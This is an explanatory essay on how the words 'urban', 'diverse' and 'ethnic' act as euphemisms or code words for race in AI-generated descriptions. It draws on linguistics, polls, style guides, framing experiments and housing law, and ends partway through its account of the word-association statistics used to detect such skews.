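# "Urban", "diverse" and "ethnic" as stand-ins for race in AI-generated text

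## What does it mean for a word to stand in for race?

"Urban", "diverse" and "ethnic" are ordinary adjectives that many speakers also use to indicate a person's race without naming it. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) compared what AI models wrote about closely matched images of Black and white people. They found that all three words were more typical of the text about Black people, and said that such words can be euphemisms for "Black", depending on context.

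Suppose a system receives two photographs of a woman in a grey coat reading a paperback at the same bus stop. The photographs differ only in that one woman is white and the other is Black. For the white woman, the system writes, "A woman in a grey coat reads while she waits for the bus." For the Black woman, it writes, "An urban woman in a grey coat reads while she waits for the bus." Neither sentence mentions race, and nobody asked about it. Both women are on the same city street, so "urban" in its literal sense fits either of them, but the word appears only in the description of the Black woman, and a reader has to work out why.

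### The two senses of each word

"Urban" began as a word about places. It comes from the Latin for "city" and has been in common use since the nineteenth century, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Keyword* entry. In the United States, urban/suburban has since largely replaced urban/rural, partly because it works as shorthand for non-white/white. Businesses also use "urban" for Black or Hispanic culture, as in "urban contemporary" radio stations, which play mostly hip-hop and rap. Dictionary.com's entry *urban* lists the city senses first and ends with one it labels offensive, a euphemism for Black or African American. Its example concerns a drug problem among "the urban residents in this small town". That phrase singles out a group only if "urban" refers to race, since the literal meaning would apply to everyone in the town or to no one.

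"Diverse" properly describes a collection. Radical Copyeditor's *Should I Use the Adjective “Diverse”?* (2017) distinguishes between differing from one another and differing from whatever passes for the norm. In the first sense, a class or a city can be diverse but a single person cannot, although someone with ancestors from three continents can have a "diverse racial background" because the background has several parts. In a job advertisement, the same phrase often just means "not white". Dictionary.com's entry *diverse* records a sense between the two, in which a group has members from several social or cultural groups, "especially" minorities. One of its examples, from a BBC story of November 2026, mentions hopes for "more diverse actresses" from film markets such as China, India or Nigeria. That could mean a more varied set of actresses, or more actresses who are not white.

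People sometimes use "diverse" to describe one person. Lighter (2018), in *Diverse = not white*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, quoted a line from a television soap opera that praises a woman for facing challenges "for being diverse and a female". In the same thread, David Wilton checked a radio reporter's claim that one congressional district in Massachusetts was much less diverse than one in New York. The New York district was 50 percent Hispanic, 18 percent white, 16 percent Asian and 11 percent Black. The Massachusetts district was 34 percent white, 27 percent Black, 22 percent Hispanic and 11 percent Asian. Two residents chosen at random belong to different groups about 67 percent of the time in the New York district and about 75 percent of the time in the Massachusetts one. The Massachusetts district is therefore more diverse in the literal sense, although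 the New York district is less white.

The dispute over "ethnic" is about who has an ethnicity. In one sense everyone does, since the word relates to any people with a common culture, religion or language. The Women's Media Center's *ethnic/ethnics* entry uses this sense ("by definition everybody is ethnic") and quotes a writer who considers Margaret Thatcher and Bach as ethnic as Indira Gandhi. The second sense in Britannica Dictionary's *ethnic* covers only groups whose culture differs from the main culture of a country. Dictionary.com's entry *ethnic* extends the word to a person whose looks or accent lead others to see them as a member of a minority, as in "Her new boyfriend looks ethnic to me." The narrow sense is old, as the Middle English word meant "heathen".

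When used to stand in for race, "urban" refers mainly to Black people, while "diverse" and "ethnic" can refer to anyone who is not white. Calling a Black man "ethnic" in a caption is therefore less specific than calling him "Black", and conveys mainly that he is not white.

### Marked and unmarked

The narrow sense of "ethnic" only works if the majority counts as having no ethnicity worth mentioning. Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) explains the idea with an example from grammar, where an English plural carries a mark, the final -s, and the singular carries none. In 1982 the linguist Linda Waugh applied the idea to social categories, observing that American texts usually mention white people without reference to race and often give non-white people a racial label. A text marks a group when it mentions the group's identity, and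 leaves the group unmarked when it treats that identity as the default and doesn't state it. In "a doctor and a Black doctor walked in", both doctors have a race, but the sentence mentions only the second doctor's.

That sentence marks race with an explicit racial term, a word or phrase that names race directly, such as "Black", "white" or "African American". Mentioning only one doctor's race may be unfair, but the mention is direct. A text can therefore mark race heavily without using any euphemism.

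The reverse case is marked vocabulary, meaning words that appear much more often in descriptions of a marked group than in descriptions of the default group, whatever the words mean. Researchers often look for it in personas, which are descriptions of imagined people that a model writes on request. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports "heritage" and "culture" as typical of non-white personas, and "resilience" and "strength" as typical of Black ones. None of these words refers to a race, and a reader who sees "her resilience" in a single text can't tell the woman's skin colour from it. "Vibrant" could likewise appear far more often for Black subjects while meaning "lively" each time. A stereotype may well lie behind such a skew, and the skew can do harm, but it is a pattern across thousands of texts. Frequencies alone cannot show that "vibrant" is a euphemism, because that depends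 on what the word refers to in a particular sentence.

### Euphemism and code word

*A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) defines a euphemism as a mild or indirect expression used in place of another when the topic is sensitive. It describes a competition for programs that had to tell euphemistic uses of a phrase from literal ones. "Between jobs" is a euphemism when it describes an unemployed talent agent, but literal in a sentence about choosing between jobs and the environment. The competition used 1,965 short passages containing 129 such phrases. Human annotators judged 1,382 of the passages euphemistic and the rest literal, though they sometimes disagreed. A list of suspect words is therefore not enough to tell whether "urban" stands in for race, because the same word can be a euphemism in one sentence and a plain description in another.

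A euphemism for race is a word that someone uses in place of a racial label to convey race. A code word has an innocent literal meaning, but many hearers also infer race from it, whether or not the speaker intends them to. The two overlap a good deal, and writers disagree on the boundary. Lee and colleagues exclude code words from their definition of euphemism but note that some researchers include them. The Diversity Style Guide's entry for *urban* calls the word both a euphemism and a code word within two sentences.

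A word is a euphemism if it is a softer substitute for a racial label that would have fitted, and a code word if it makes its audience think of race. When a city planner writes about "urban poverty" and means poverty in cities, "urban" is not a euphemism because it does not replace a racial label. But some readers will still picture Black residents, and for them "urban" has worked as a code word.

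### A catalogue of racial code words

The widest survey of such language is *Deconstructing racial code words* (Pfeiffer and Hu, 2024), by a planning scholar and a legal scholar. They searched Google Scholar and their university libraries and collected 1,356 texts that touched on race, communication, code and bias. They kept the 97 English-language academic works published since 2000 that contained code words and used real speech or writing from the United States after 1967, excluding fiction and controlled experiments. They then extracted candidate words, checked each other's choices and debated discrepancies until the list stopped changing, which reduced it from 1,197 candidates to 734.

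Of the 734, 45 percent referred to Black people, 25 percent to white people and 11 percent to Latinx people. "Diversity" was the most common code word for Black people, for Latinx people and for other minorities. The most common code words for whiteness were "America" and "American", "suburb" and "law and order".

Pfeiffer and Hu describe three linguistic mechanisms. Euphemism replaces a harsh statement with a milder one, as when a master's student calls her classes "not diverse" instead of saying that they have no minority students. Metonymy refers to a thing by naming something closely connected with it. When a bar's rule is "no Timberlands at the door", the brand of boot stands for Black men. Speakers likewise use "urban" and "inner city", which describe places, to refer to the people they imagine living there. Othering separates "us" from "them", usually with harsher words such as "illegals".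 One expression can use several mechanisms at once. For example, "urban" in the bus-stop caption is a metonymy that serves as a euphemism.

Pfeiffer and Hu's definition of a code word is stricter than the one above because it requires a positive or negative value judgment, but it is also looser because their list includes a few outright slurs, which have no innocent sense. Their sample is limited, as they partly acknowledge, because it comes from scholars who were already writing about race talk and who quoted the striking cases. It is good evidence of the forms that code words take, but almost no evidence of how often an ordinary use of "urban" is racial, because nobody counted the innocent uses.

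The paper ends with a "racial meaning decoding tool" for suspected words, which awards one point for each of three findings:

1. The words fit one of eight recurring themes about racial groups, such as minorities as a contagion that spreads into white areas.
2. Their use could make racial power less equal, for instance by supporting a policy that excludes people.
3. They work through euphemism, metonymy or othering.

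Words that score two or three points in total are potentially coded. Ideally two people score them, and a point counts only if both agree. In one example, which scores three, a resident of a mostly white Arizona suburb opposes denser housing because they "didn't move here to be in an urban city". In another, residents of a mostly white small town object that housing for mine workers will bring in a "transient" population. This example scores one because most miners in the region are white, which makes both the theme and the effect uncertain.

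The tool usefully requires analysts to give reasons, but the points are less independent than they look. In the suburban example, all three rest on the single fact that minorities in the region tend to live in dense housing in the central city. The tool also suits policy arguments better than descriptions of people. The invented caption would earn a point for metonymy but probably none for theme or effect, since a woman reading at a bus stop poses no threat and the sentence affects no decision. The tool would therefore rate the caption "likely not" coded, even though the word was used only for the Black woman.

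### How a hearer gets from the word to race

Pfeiffer and Hu catalogue code words but don't settle where the racial message comes from. In *Code words in political discourse*, the philosopher Justin Khoo (2017) argues that code words have only their literal meaning and that hearers supply the racial message themselves.

Khoo starts from an experiment that Ismail White published in 2007. Participants read a made-up news story in which a congressman defended food stamps and Medicaid as a safety net for many "African American", "inner city", "poor" or "American" families, depending on the version. Among white participants, racial prejudice became a significantly stronger predictor of opposition to food stamps only in the "inner city" version. Naming African Americans outright did not have that effect. The usual explanation, which Khoo takes from the political scientist Tali Mendelberg, is that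 people do not want to appear racist, even to themselves. An indirect phrase lets them oppose a programme on racial grounds and attribute their opposition to something else.

Khoo argues that "inner city" does not have a second, racial meaning. He compares it with "funny", which can mean humorous or strange, so one can say without contradiction that Smith is a funny man who is not humorous. If "inner city" could mean "poor and African American", one could likewise speak of an inner city pastor who is from, works and lives in the suburbs, but that sounds contradictory to Khoo. The philosopher Jason Stanley makes a subtler proposal, that the racial content is in the background of the meaning, much as "John stopped smoking" takes for granted that John used to smoke. Such background content is hard to cancel, so nobody can sensibly add that John never smoked. But one can say coherently, even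 if falsely, that food stamps help many inner city families, most of whom are white.

The remaining explanation is ordinary inference. The Philosophers' Magazine gives the example of a speaker who says only that a man went outside without an umbrella. Listeners who believe that people without umbrellas get wet in the rain will conclude that he got wet. Similarly, when a politician says that a programme will benefit the inner city, a listener who already believes that the inner city is mostly poor and Black concludes that the programme will benefit poor Black people. The listener may not notice drawing the conclusion, and the politician can truthfully deny having said it. The belief can also be about the word itself. Someone who has noticed that people say "urban" when they mean "Black" will read the bus-stop caption that way, even with no view about who lives in cities.

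On the received view, a dog whistle is a message that insiders hear and other listeners miss. Khoo's example is George W. Bush's use of "wonder-working power" in a State of the Union address. The phrase comes from a Christian hymn, and most other listeners would have missed the reference. "Inner city" doesn't require special knowledge, because the stereotype behind it is common knowledge, even among people who reject it. Khoo would explain both cases by the inferences listeners draw, so the speaker's intention doesn't matter. A politician who has no idea who lives in the inner city, or what others believe about it, would still lead the same listeners to the same conclusion. It is less clear whether dog whistling proper requires intent. Quaranto, in *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, considers the question neglected.

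Khoo holds the theory provisionally. On a rival account, "inner city" merely calls up the idea of race by association, without inference, and he did not think the experiments could yet decide between the two. His analysis of "inner city" may also not fully apply to the three adjectives. "The urban residents in this small town" makes good sense on the racial reading and hardly any on the literal one, so "urban" seems to pass the test for ambiguity that "inner city" fails. The same applies to calling a woman "diverse and a female". Khoo could reply that these uses are figurative, like calling someone's Jewish humour a "New York sense of humor", but that reply is harder to defend once a dictionary lists the sense. Most likely, "urban" can convey race by inference alone in a city scene, but carries the racial meaning itself where the literal sense does not fit.

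### How a model comes to describe a person

Intention matters here because the writer is a machine. Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. To describe a person, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. A request for a persona may name the group, as in this prompt from Cheng and colleagues: "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." A vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text, may get no such label. The four that Fraser and Kiritchenko studied, all from 2023, use a connecting module to join an existing language model to a visual encoder, which turns a picture into numbers. Their developers generally trained them first on millions of captioned images and then on examples of instructions about images. Skin tone and hair reach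 the language model only as part of the encoder's numbers, where they can make some words more probable and others less.

A model can produce "urban" without intending to avoid the word "Black". The term "code word" doesn't require that intent, so it can be applied to machine text without adjustment. "Euphemism" usually implies a speaker who is being delicate, so when applied to a model's output it has to refer to the word's function in the sentence. In the bus-stop caption, both women could be called city-dwelling, but "urban" describes only the one who is Black, so it functions as a substitute for "Black".

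## How do readers take these words?

Whether "urban" in a caption works as a code word depends on its readers. Polls and newspaper callouts about which words people dislike or avoid can show what people object to when they consider a word on its own, but not what they infer when they read it in a sentence. Style guides show which uses professional editors consider risky. In experiments, researchers change one phrase in a text and measure what readers then think. This can reveal that a phrase makes race affect the judgments of readers who feel no offence and notice nothing.

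### Words that people say they dislike

The New York Times' *What Racial Terms Make You Cringe?* (March 2017) lists terms that bothered the staff of a weekly newsletter on race, including "ethnic", "urban", "exotic" and "diversity hire". The correspondent John Eligon told of a white boss who assigned a Black employee to a study of Black patients, then assured her that her being "ethnic" was not the reason. Eligon asked what makes a Black person ethnic and a white person not. He thought that someone more at ease with the subject would have known that she was "just black".

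The art director Bernadette Dashiell chose "urban", as in Best Urban Contemporary Album, the Grammy that Beyoncé had won the month before. She left open whether the label was a good thing, but wrote that "either way it just feels like code for black". A reader can take the word as code for race without deciding whether it is an insult. Sona Patel had a different complaint about "diversity hire", which she said suggests that a company hired someone for their identity and perhaps passed over better candidates.

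The newsletter printed the paper's style manual beside some of the complaints, and the two sometimes conflicted. Under the manual, reporters could use "ethnic" freely as an adjective but had to avoid it as a noun, so the boss's choice of word followed the rule.

A week later, The New York Times' *Readers Respond* (2017) printed about thirty replies out of hundreds. One reader called "inner city" an arch way to say that someone is Black. Another found "ethnic" just as offensive in the supermarket, where the aisle with that name holds matzo, taco shells and soy sauce. A third, an older Black woman, said she asks people what they mean whenever they say "ghetto", and that the conversation usually becomes awkward. None of the printed replies objected to "urban".

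Readers also objected to words that a careful writer might choose instead. One disliked "African-American" and had gone back to "black", while another recommended "Afro-descendant" to avoid the negative associations of the colour black. Others rejected "minority", "Caucasian" and "race" itself. McGirt (2017) reports in *Blocking Out Words and Phrases and Clauses* that Twitter users also objected to "Hispanic", "African American" and "the Black community". The playwright Anna Deavere Smith added "diversity" and "multicultural".

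A callout for words that make people cringe mostly attracts people who dislike such words, and editors then pick the most interesting answers. The replies are therefore good evidence of why people dislike a word, but not of how common the dislike is.

### What polls add

The closest evidence from a representative sample concerns explicit labels. In June 2021, Ipsos (2021) asked 1,010 American adults whether they had a favourable or unfavourable opinion of using various terms to identify racial or ethnic groups. The poll compared terms that name a group directly with broader ones, but it did not include "urban", "diverse" or "ethnic".

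| Term | Favourable | Unfavourable | Never heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 81% | 13% | 4% |
| African American | 72% | 22% | 3% |
| Minority | 50% | 41% | 7% |
| Person of color | 46% | 44% | 7% |
| Black and Brown person | 46% | 45% | 8% |
| BIPOC ("Black, Indigenous and people of color") | 18% | 16% | 63% |

Respondents liked "Black" far better than any of the umbrella terms. Novelty can't explain the whole gap, because 41 percent disliked "minority", which is an old and familiar word. These figures don't support avoiding "Black" for fear of offending people. However, Ipsos published the answers by political party, not by race, so the 81 percent includes many people the word does not describe.

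The same poll asked how people feel when someone describes their race with a term they don't prefer, excluding explicitly racist terms. Sixty-eight percent were unbothered, 20 percent annoyed and 7 percent offended (10 percent among Democrats). Most respondents probably had alternative labels in mind, such as "African American" for someone who prefers "Black", so the 7 percent is not an estimate of how many would take offence at "an urban woman".

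A larger poll was about use instead of offence. For *Quiz*, Bui, Chodosh and colleagues had Morning Consult ask 4,423 adults in December 2022 whether they would use particular words. More than 70 percent would not say "spaz", nearly three-quarters would say "third world country", and more than 80 percent still used "master bedroom". Black Americans preferred "Black" as a label. The discussion published with the results covers new racial labels such as "Latinx" at length, but not "urban", "diverse" or "ethnic".

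Bui and colleagues acknowledged that the question was simple because word choice depends so much on context. One of them suspected that some people had read the item on "spaz" as asking whether one should call people nasty names at all. "Urban" would cause a worse problem in such a poll. Nearly everyone would say they use the word because they use it about cities, so we would learn nothing about the racial sense from their answers.

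In a Pew Research Center survey, 61 percent of Americans said people generally do not agree on what counts as racist language, while 38 percent said they do. Six in ten of those who consider it very important to avoid offensive language said it was easy to know what would offend, compared with 41 percent of those who consider it unimportant.

### What editors advise

Editors who write style guides can distinguish between uses of the same word, which a poll cannot do. The Diversity Style Guide warns that *urban* in "urban music", "urban fiction" and "urban comedy" often stands for Black culture and sometimes implies poverty and crime. It accepts the word in a neutral context, such as rising housing values in "the urban neighborhood". It describes *inner city* as a euphemism for poorer districts, which are sometimes but not always Black. It suggests "city center", "downtown" or "central urban"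 when the writer means the location, and "low-income" or "under-resourced" when the writer means the poverty.

The National Association of Black Journalists (NABJ) treats "ghetto", "inner city" and "urban" as synonyms for the parts of cities where poor people or Black people live. In its style guide, which draws on the Associated Press Stylebook and other guides and was revised in February 2025, NABJ covers the three terms in a single entry. It tells reporters to avoid them because of their negative connotations, and usually to name the neighbourhood instead. Maggio, in *Unspinning the Spin*, also treats "urban" and "inner city" as equivalents. She considers both a code for "ethnic minorities and their problems", and thinks "suburban" signals white, middle-class wholesomeness.

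NABJ's guide applies "diversity" to groups, as in a company with a diverse staff, and adds that the word is not limited to race. But using these words as stand-ins for race is a hard habit to break, and even this guide begins its entry on hip-hop by calling it "urban music".

The music industry had by then begun to drop that label. According to the *urban* entry, the Recording Academy, which presents the Grammys, and some major record companies and radio stations announced in 2020 that they would stop using "urban music". The award that Dashiell had written about became Best Progressive R&B Album, although the Academy kept "urban" in the name of a Latin category. The announcements came in June, soon after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, when many American companies were reconsidering their language. They show that executives had come to see the word as a liability,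 but not how many listeners minded it.

Global Press Journal, a news organisation whose reporters cover the places where they live, has the strictest rule for "ethnic": "Don't use it", except in quotations. Nieman Reports' *Why We Banned the Word “Ethnic”* explains the decision through one journalist's experience with the war in Bosnia. Everything she read as a young reporter attributed the war to "ethnic tension", but none of the dozens of Bosnians she interviewed used the phrase. They described inherited memories of violence, a religious divide among people with the same ancestry, and nationalists who turned small slights into serious grievances. Similarly, "ethnic tension" in the Democratic Republic of Congo might be a land dispute between two neighbouring communities.

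### Are such lists policing harmless words?

*What Americans Think About the “Language Wars”*, from The Liberal Patriot, explains why many people find this kind of advice irritating. New rules tend to come from universities, activists and the media, whose views are unrepresentative. The rules change quickly, so a person can break one without knowing it exists. They also often don't come from the group they are supposed to protect. In polls, only about 2 to 4 percent of Hispanic Americans say they use "Latinx", and a sizable share find it offensive. The linguist John McWhorter, one of Bui's co-authors, adds that changing how people talk does not reliably change how they think.

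"Master bedroom" supports the objectors' case. Many estate agents dropped the phrase in 2020 because it might recall slavery. But, as Bui and colleagues note, the term seems to date only from the early twentieth century, and it did not begin as a name for the room where slaves' masters slept. One could argue that "urban" is equally innocent, since it has meant "of a city" for two centuries.

The comparison fails because nobody says "master" to indicate that a bedroom's owner is white, whereas people do say "urban" to indicate that someone is Black. The guides address a sense that dictionaries record, and most of them don't restrict the literal sense. Global Press Journal's rule is broader, but its editors object that "ethnic" is vague, not that it is evil. Vagueness would be a fault even if the word had offended nobody.

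McWhorter's complaint about jargon also applies poorly here. He objects to labels such as "BIPOC" that experts hand down to everyone else, but the direct alternative to "an urban woman" or "an ethnic woman" is often "a Black woman", which is already ordinary language. McWhorter himself considers "Black" the "warmer and truer term" among Black people.

The objection is stronger against a total ban. "Ethnic" is precise in "ethnic Albanians in Kosovo", and avoiding it might make a reporter's sentence longer and less clear. The objectors are also right that editors can mistake their own discomfort for that of the people described. The guides are based on professional judgment, and we can't tell from the 2017 callout how many Black Americans share that judgment.

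### What "inner city" does to an opinion

People may not know how a word affects them, or may not admit it, so political scientists randomly assign different wordings of a question and check whether different attitudes predict the answers. For example, white people's support for a policy might be unrelated to their views about Black people when the question uses neutral words, but closely related to those views when it includes "inner city". In that case, the phrase has brought race into the judgment. This can happen even if average support stays the same.

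In *Playing the Race Card in the Post–Willie Horton Era* (2005), Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked white Americans whether to spend money on prisons to lock up violent criminals or on programmes against poverty. A random half heard "violent inner city criminals" instead of "violent criminals". Racial attitudes, including stereotypes of Black people, were much more strongly linked to the answers of those who heard "inner city". With that wording, respondents who held negative views of Black people became the most likely to choose prisons, while the phrase had limited effect on those with more positive views.

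The effect therefore depended on what the reader already believed. This fits Khoo's account of code words but does not rule out the rival account.

Ismail White (2007), in *When Race Matters and When It Doesn’t*, asked whether Black readers respond in the same way. Most earlier work had studied only white people. His food stamps experiment, which Khoo used in his argument about code words, was the second of two. The first concerned the coming invasion of Iraq. In February and March 2003, 133 Black and 101 white participants in Michigan and Louisiana read about an invented debate between two congressmen. The Democrat always opposed the war, but his reasons differed between versions:

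- In one version, he said that the soldiers in danger came from "poor, Black and Hispanic families".
- In another, he did not mention race and said that his constituents wanted a war on poverty, layoffs and inadequate healthcare.
- In the last, he said that the United States needed the support of the United Nations and its allies.

A control group read about floppy disks. The white participants most hostile to Black people became far more supportive of the war after reading the version about poverty. The version that named Black and Hispanic soldiers did not have that effect. Among Black participants, only the version about soldiers changed the basis of their opinions. After reading it, those who felt most strongly that their own fate was tied to that of Black people supported the war about half as much as those who felt no such tie.

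The second experiment, conducted in 2006 with 160 Black and 181 white participants in Texas and Louisiana, changed only the description of the families who would lose food stamps and other benefits. The table gives the predicted difference in support for food stamp spending (measured from 0 to 1) between people at the top and bottom of each attitude scale. For white participants, the attitude is resentment of Black people, which White measured through stereotypes. For Black participants, it is identification with Black people as a group.

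| Families in the article | White participants: resentment | Black participants: identification |
|---|---|---|
| No article on welfare | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| "African-American" | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| "Inner-city" | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| "Poor" | −0.13 | 0.15 |
| "Working American" | 0.08 | −0.01 |

The −0.54 for "inner-city" is the effect on white participants that Khoo cited. Among white participants who read that version, the most resentful were less than half as supportive of spending as the least resentful. Among Black participants, the explicit label linked group identification to support for food stamps, while "inner-city" barely changed that relationship. "Poor" also produced a significant change, but this result is weak. Its figure of 0.15 is indistinguishable from zero, and the change looks large mainly because the control group's figure happened to be negative.

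"Inner-city" did affect Black readers in another way. When asked for the three most important issues facing the country, 37 percent of Black participants who had read that version mentioned crime, compared with 19 percent in the control group. Support for the food stamps programme was particularly low among Black readers who identified strongly with their group and were also concerned about crime. White suggests that the phrase brought to mind a part of the Black community that these readers wanted to distance themselves from. The phrase may have had a racial meaning for them too, but it did not make them think of a shared interest.

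Among white participants, 24 percent also mentioned crime after reading "inner-city" and 20 percent after reading "African-American", compared with 2 percent in the control group. Naming the group directly avoids the ambiguity of a code word, but it also seems to have called up a stereotype, even though resentment did not then shape opinions about food stamps.

These experiments have limits. In the second, only 30 to 39 readers of each race saw each version, so a handful of people could move the percentages on crime. Most of the readers were also young and had some college education. More importantly, the researchers tested "inner city" in arguments about public policy, whereas someone reading a caption such as "An urban woman reads at the bus stop" is not being asked to decide anything about prisons or welfare. "Urban" also has many more uses unrelated to race than "inner city" does, so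 it may call race to mind less reliably.

The experiments and polls above used only articles and questions written by people. Readers who knew that a machine had written the caption might be less inclined to suspect a motive, or might assume that the system had detected something relevant about the woman. On Khoo's account, however, they can draw the same conclusion whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence.

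### Who counts as diverse?

Readers largely agree on what "inner city" refers to, but they disagree about what "diverse" describes. *Diverse According to Whom?* (Bauman, Trawalter and Unzueta, 2014) reports three experiments in which people judged the diversity of groups. Participants from racial minorities saw more diversity in a group that included members of their own race than in one that included members of other minorities instead. The researchers' explanation is that people who might join a group look for signs that it would treat them fairly, such as the presence of people like them, when they judge its diversity.

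To a Black reader, then, "a diverse team" may suggest that some members are Black, and the phrase may fit a team of white and Asian people less well. The experiments were about groups, so they do not show how readers understand "a diverse woman".

People can evidently support diversity and still dislike the vocabulary that goes with it. In a Harris Poll reported in Axios' *Chart* (January 2024), most Americans supported diversity in the workplace, but roughly half of Republican voters and 27 percent of Democrats found the label "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) divisive. Voters of both parties also found "underrepresented" alienating.

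In 2025, under the second Trump administration, US agencies told staff to limit or avoid a long list of words that included "diverse" and "diversity". As a result, some readers may now take "diverse" as a sign of the writer's politics as well as the subject's race. The Harris figures were collected too early to test this, and they concern "DEI", a different term with a narrower use.

### The ordinary reader in housing law

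When American courts have to decide what a word conveys about race, they usually ask about the speaker's motive. *Racial Code Words* (2023), an earlier draft of Pfeiffer and Hu's survey of code words, describes how this works in discrimination cases without direct evidence of racist intent. A plaintiff who was refused a job or a home must show that the stated reason, such as "crime" or "property values", was a pretext. If the plaintiff succeeds, the court treats the language as racially coded, and otherwise it does not. One way to prove pretext is to show that the defendant applied the reason only to some people. Pfeiffer and Hu point out that a defendant who acts on a coded reason every time is therefore harder to catch than one who does so occasionally.

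The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids publishing housing advertisements that indicate a racial preference, and courts ask what an advertisement would suggest to an ordinary reader. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court described that reader as neither the most suspicious citizen nor the least sensitive. The plaintiffs complained that the people pictured in the newspaper's property advertisements over twenty years had been almost all white. The court allowed the case to proceed. It reasoned that an advertisement indicates a preference if it would discourage an ordinary reader of a particular race from answering it, and that a plaintiff need not prove that the advertiser intended this.

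The test comes from the courts' reading of the statute, so it would still apply if the housing department withdrew its guidance. The guidance does give some idea of which wording is unlawful. In 1995 the department told its staff that describing a neighbourhood in racial terms could make an advertiser liable, but neutral phrases such as "master bedroom" and "desirable neighborhood" were no basis for a complaint.

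Suppose an estate agent asks a language model to write a listing for a flat in a mostly Black part of a city. If the model writes "in an urban neighbourhood, five minutes from the train", an ordinary reader will take "urban" to describe the location. "Ideal for urban tenants" is riskier. Any tenant of the flat will live in a city, so the literal sense of "urban" excludes nobody, and a reader may conclude that the agent wants Black tenants, or does not want others. "In a diverse neighbourhood" is harder to judge because it describes the neighbours. One reader may take it as a welcome to everyone, and another as a discreet warning that the neighbours are not white.

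The agent could not escape liability by arguing that the model had no intentions, since the test does not require intent and the agent published the listing. The reasoning in *Ragin* also suggests that a pattern of listings could matter where a single listing would not. If an agency's model described flats in Black districts as "diverse" and "urban" and similar flats in white districts as "quiet" and "established", a plaintiff could argue that the listings together steered readers by race. The court would then have to consider readers of each race separately, which is sensible because Black and white participants in White's experiments responded differently to the same phrase.

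## How are the words that separate two groups' descriptions found?

Lexical association analysis compares two sets of texts statistically to identify the words more typical of one set than of the other. For example, it can show whether a model calls Black neighbourhoods "diverse" more often than white ones across a few thousand property listings, whereas a single listing is little evidence of a pattern. Researchers don't have to choose the words in advance, so they can discover ones they hadn't suspected, such as "vibrant". But any two sets of texts differ in many words by chance, even if the model treats both groups alike.

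### From pictures to a list of words

Researchers first change only the person's apparent race and keep the scene and the rest of the prompt the same. For a vision-language model, they use parallel images, which show the same scene and differ, as far as possible, only in the person's apparent race or gender. If the images showed a Black woman on a city street and a white woman in a field, a higher count of "urban" for the Black woman might only reflect the street. For a text-only model, researchers change the racial label in the request.

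Researchers need several texts per image or group, because a model chooses each word partly at random and so its output varies. Fraser and Kiritchenko ran six prompts three times for every image. Cheng and colleagues had each model write 90 personas for every combination of race and gender.

Fraser and Kiritchenko next cleaned the text by removing punctuation, numerals and "stop words" (very common words such as "the" and "of") and putting everything in lower case. They then lemmatised it, reducing each word to its dictionary form, so that "runs" and "running" both count as "run". Finally, they joined pairs of words that often occur together, such as "parking lot". Without that step, "inner city" would be counted only as "inner" and "city".

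How the text is prepared before counting affects the results. If it is lowercased, "Black" in "a Black woman" and "black" in "a black jacket" count as the same word, so a high score for "black" may partly reflect clothing. Lemmatising still counts "diverse" and "diversity" separately, which splits the evidence for what may be a single habit. Stop lists can also remove words that matter. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compare what Democratic and Republican senators said about abortion and point out that a stop list would have deleted "her".

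The researchers then count each word, score it, discard the words that score too low and rank the rest by score. Fraser and Kiritchenko ranked by frequency instead, which puts the words users would see most often at the top. Finally, the researchers return to the sentences, because a count of 30 for "urban" does not show how many uses were "an urban woman" and how many were "an urban street".

### The association score

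Fraser and Kiritchenko's score comes from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word occurs in one group's text with how often it would occur there if its occurrences fell evenly across all the text. Let a be the word's count in the text about Black subjects and A the total number of words in that text. Let b and B be the same figures for white subjects. Then:

PMI for Black subjects = log₂ [ (a ÷ A) ÷ ((a + b) ÷ (A + B)) ]

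Suppose a model has written 50,000 words about each group, and "urban" occurs 30 times for Black subjects and 12 times for white subjects. An even split would give each group 21. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) is therefore log₂(30 ÷ 21), or about 0.51, for Black subjects and log₂(12 ÷ 21), or about −0.81, for white subjects.

The association score is the first PMI minus the second. Both contain the word's overall rate, (a + b) ÷ (A + B), which cancels out and leaves the ratio between the two groups' rates:

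association score = log₂ [ (a ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ B) ]

"Urban" occurs 0.6 times per thousand words in descriptions of Black subjects and 0.24 times in descriptions of white subjects. The ratio is 2.5 and the score is 1.32. A score of 0 means the rates are equal, 1 means the word is twice as common for Black subjects, and −1 means it is twice as common for white subjects.

Fraser and Kiritchenko kept words with scores above 0.6, which means a rate ratio above about 1.52 (2 to the power of 0.6). "Urban" would just miss the cut if its rate were 30 in one group's descriptions and 20 in the other's. The cut-off is a compromise with no basis in statistical theory. A higher one gave shorter lists of rarer words, while a lower one included words that were frequent for several groups. They also discarded words that occurred fewer than three times.

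Three is a low minimum. If a word has nothing to do with race and occurs four times in all, each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either group's text. The word stays off both lists only if it splits two and two, which happens 6 times in 16. The other 10 times, it looks typical of Black or of white subjects by chance.

Raising the minimum number of times a word must occur has limited benefit, because the most extreme ratios still tend to come from the rarest words allowed. Monroe and colleagues discuss a *Freakonomics* list of the girls' names that best signal highly educated parents, headed by Lucienne, Marie-Claire and Glynnis. A name had to occur at least ten times to qualify, and the researchers suspect that the top names barely did. In the Senate speeches, Republicans' odds of saying "baby" were 5.4 times Democrats' odds, which makes sense in a debate about abortion. The ratio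 for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

### The log-odds z-score

To deal with this, Monroe and colleagues divide the difference between the groups by its standard error, an estimate of how much the difference would vary by chance. They measure the difference in odds, meaning the number of times a word occurs divided by the number of times any other word occurs instead. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

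difference = ln [ a ÷ (A − a) ] − ln [ b ÷ (B − b) ]

z = difference ÷ √(1/a + 1/b)

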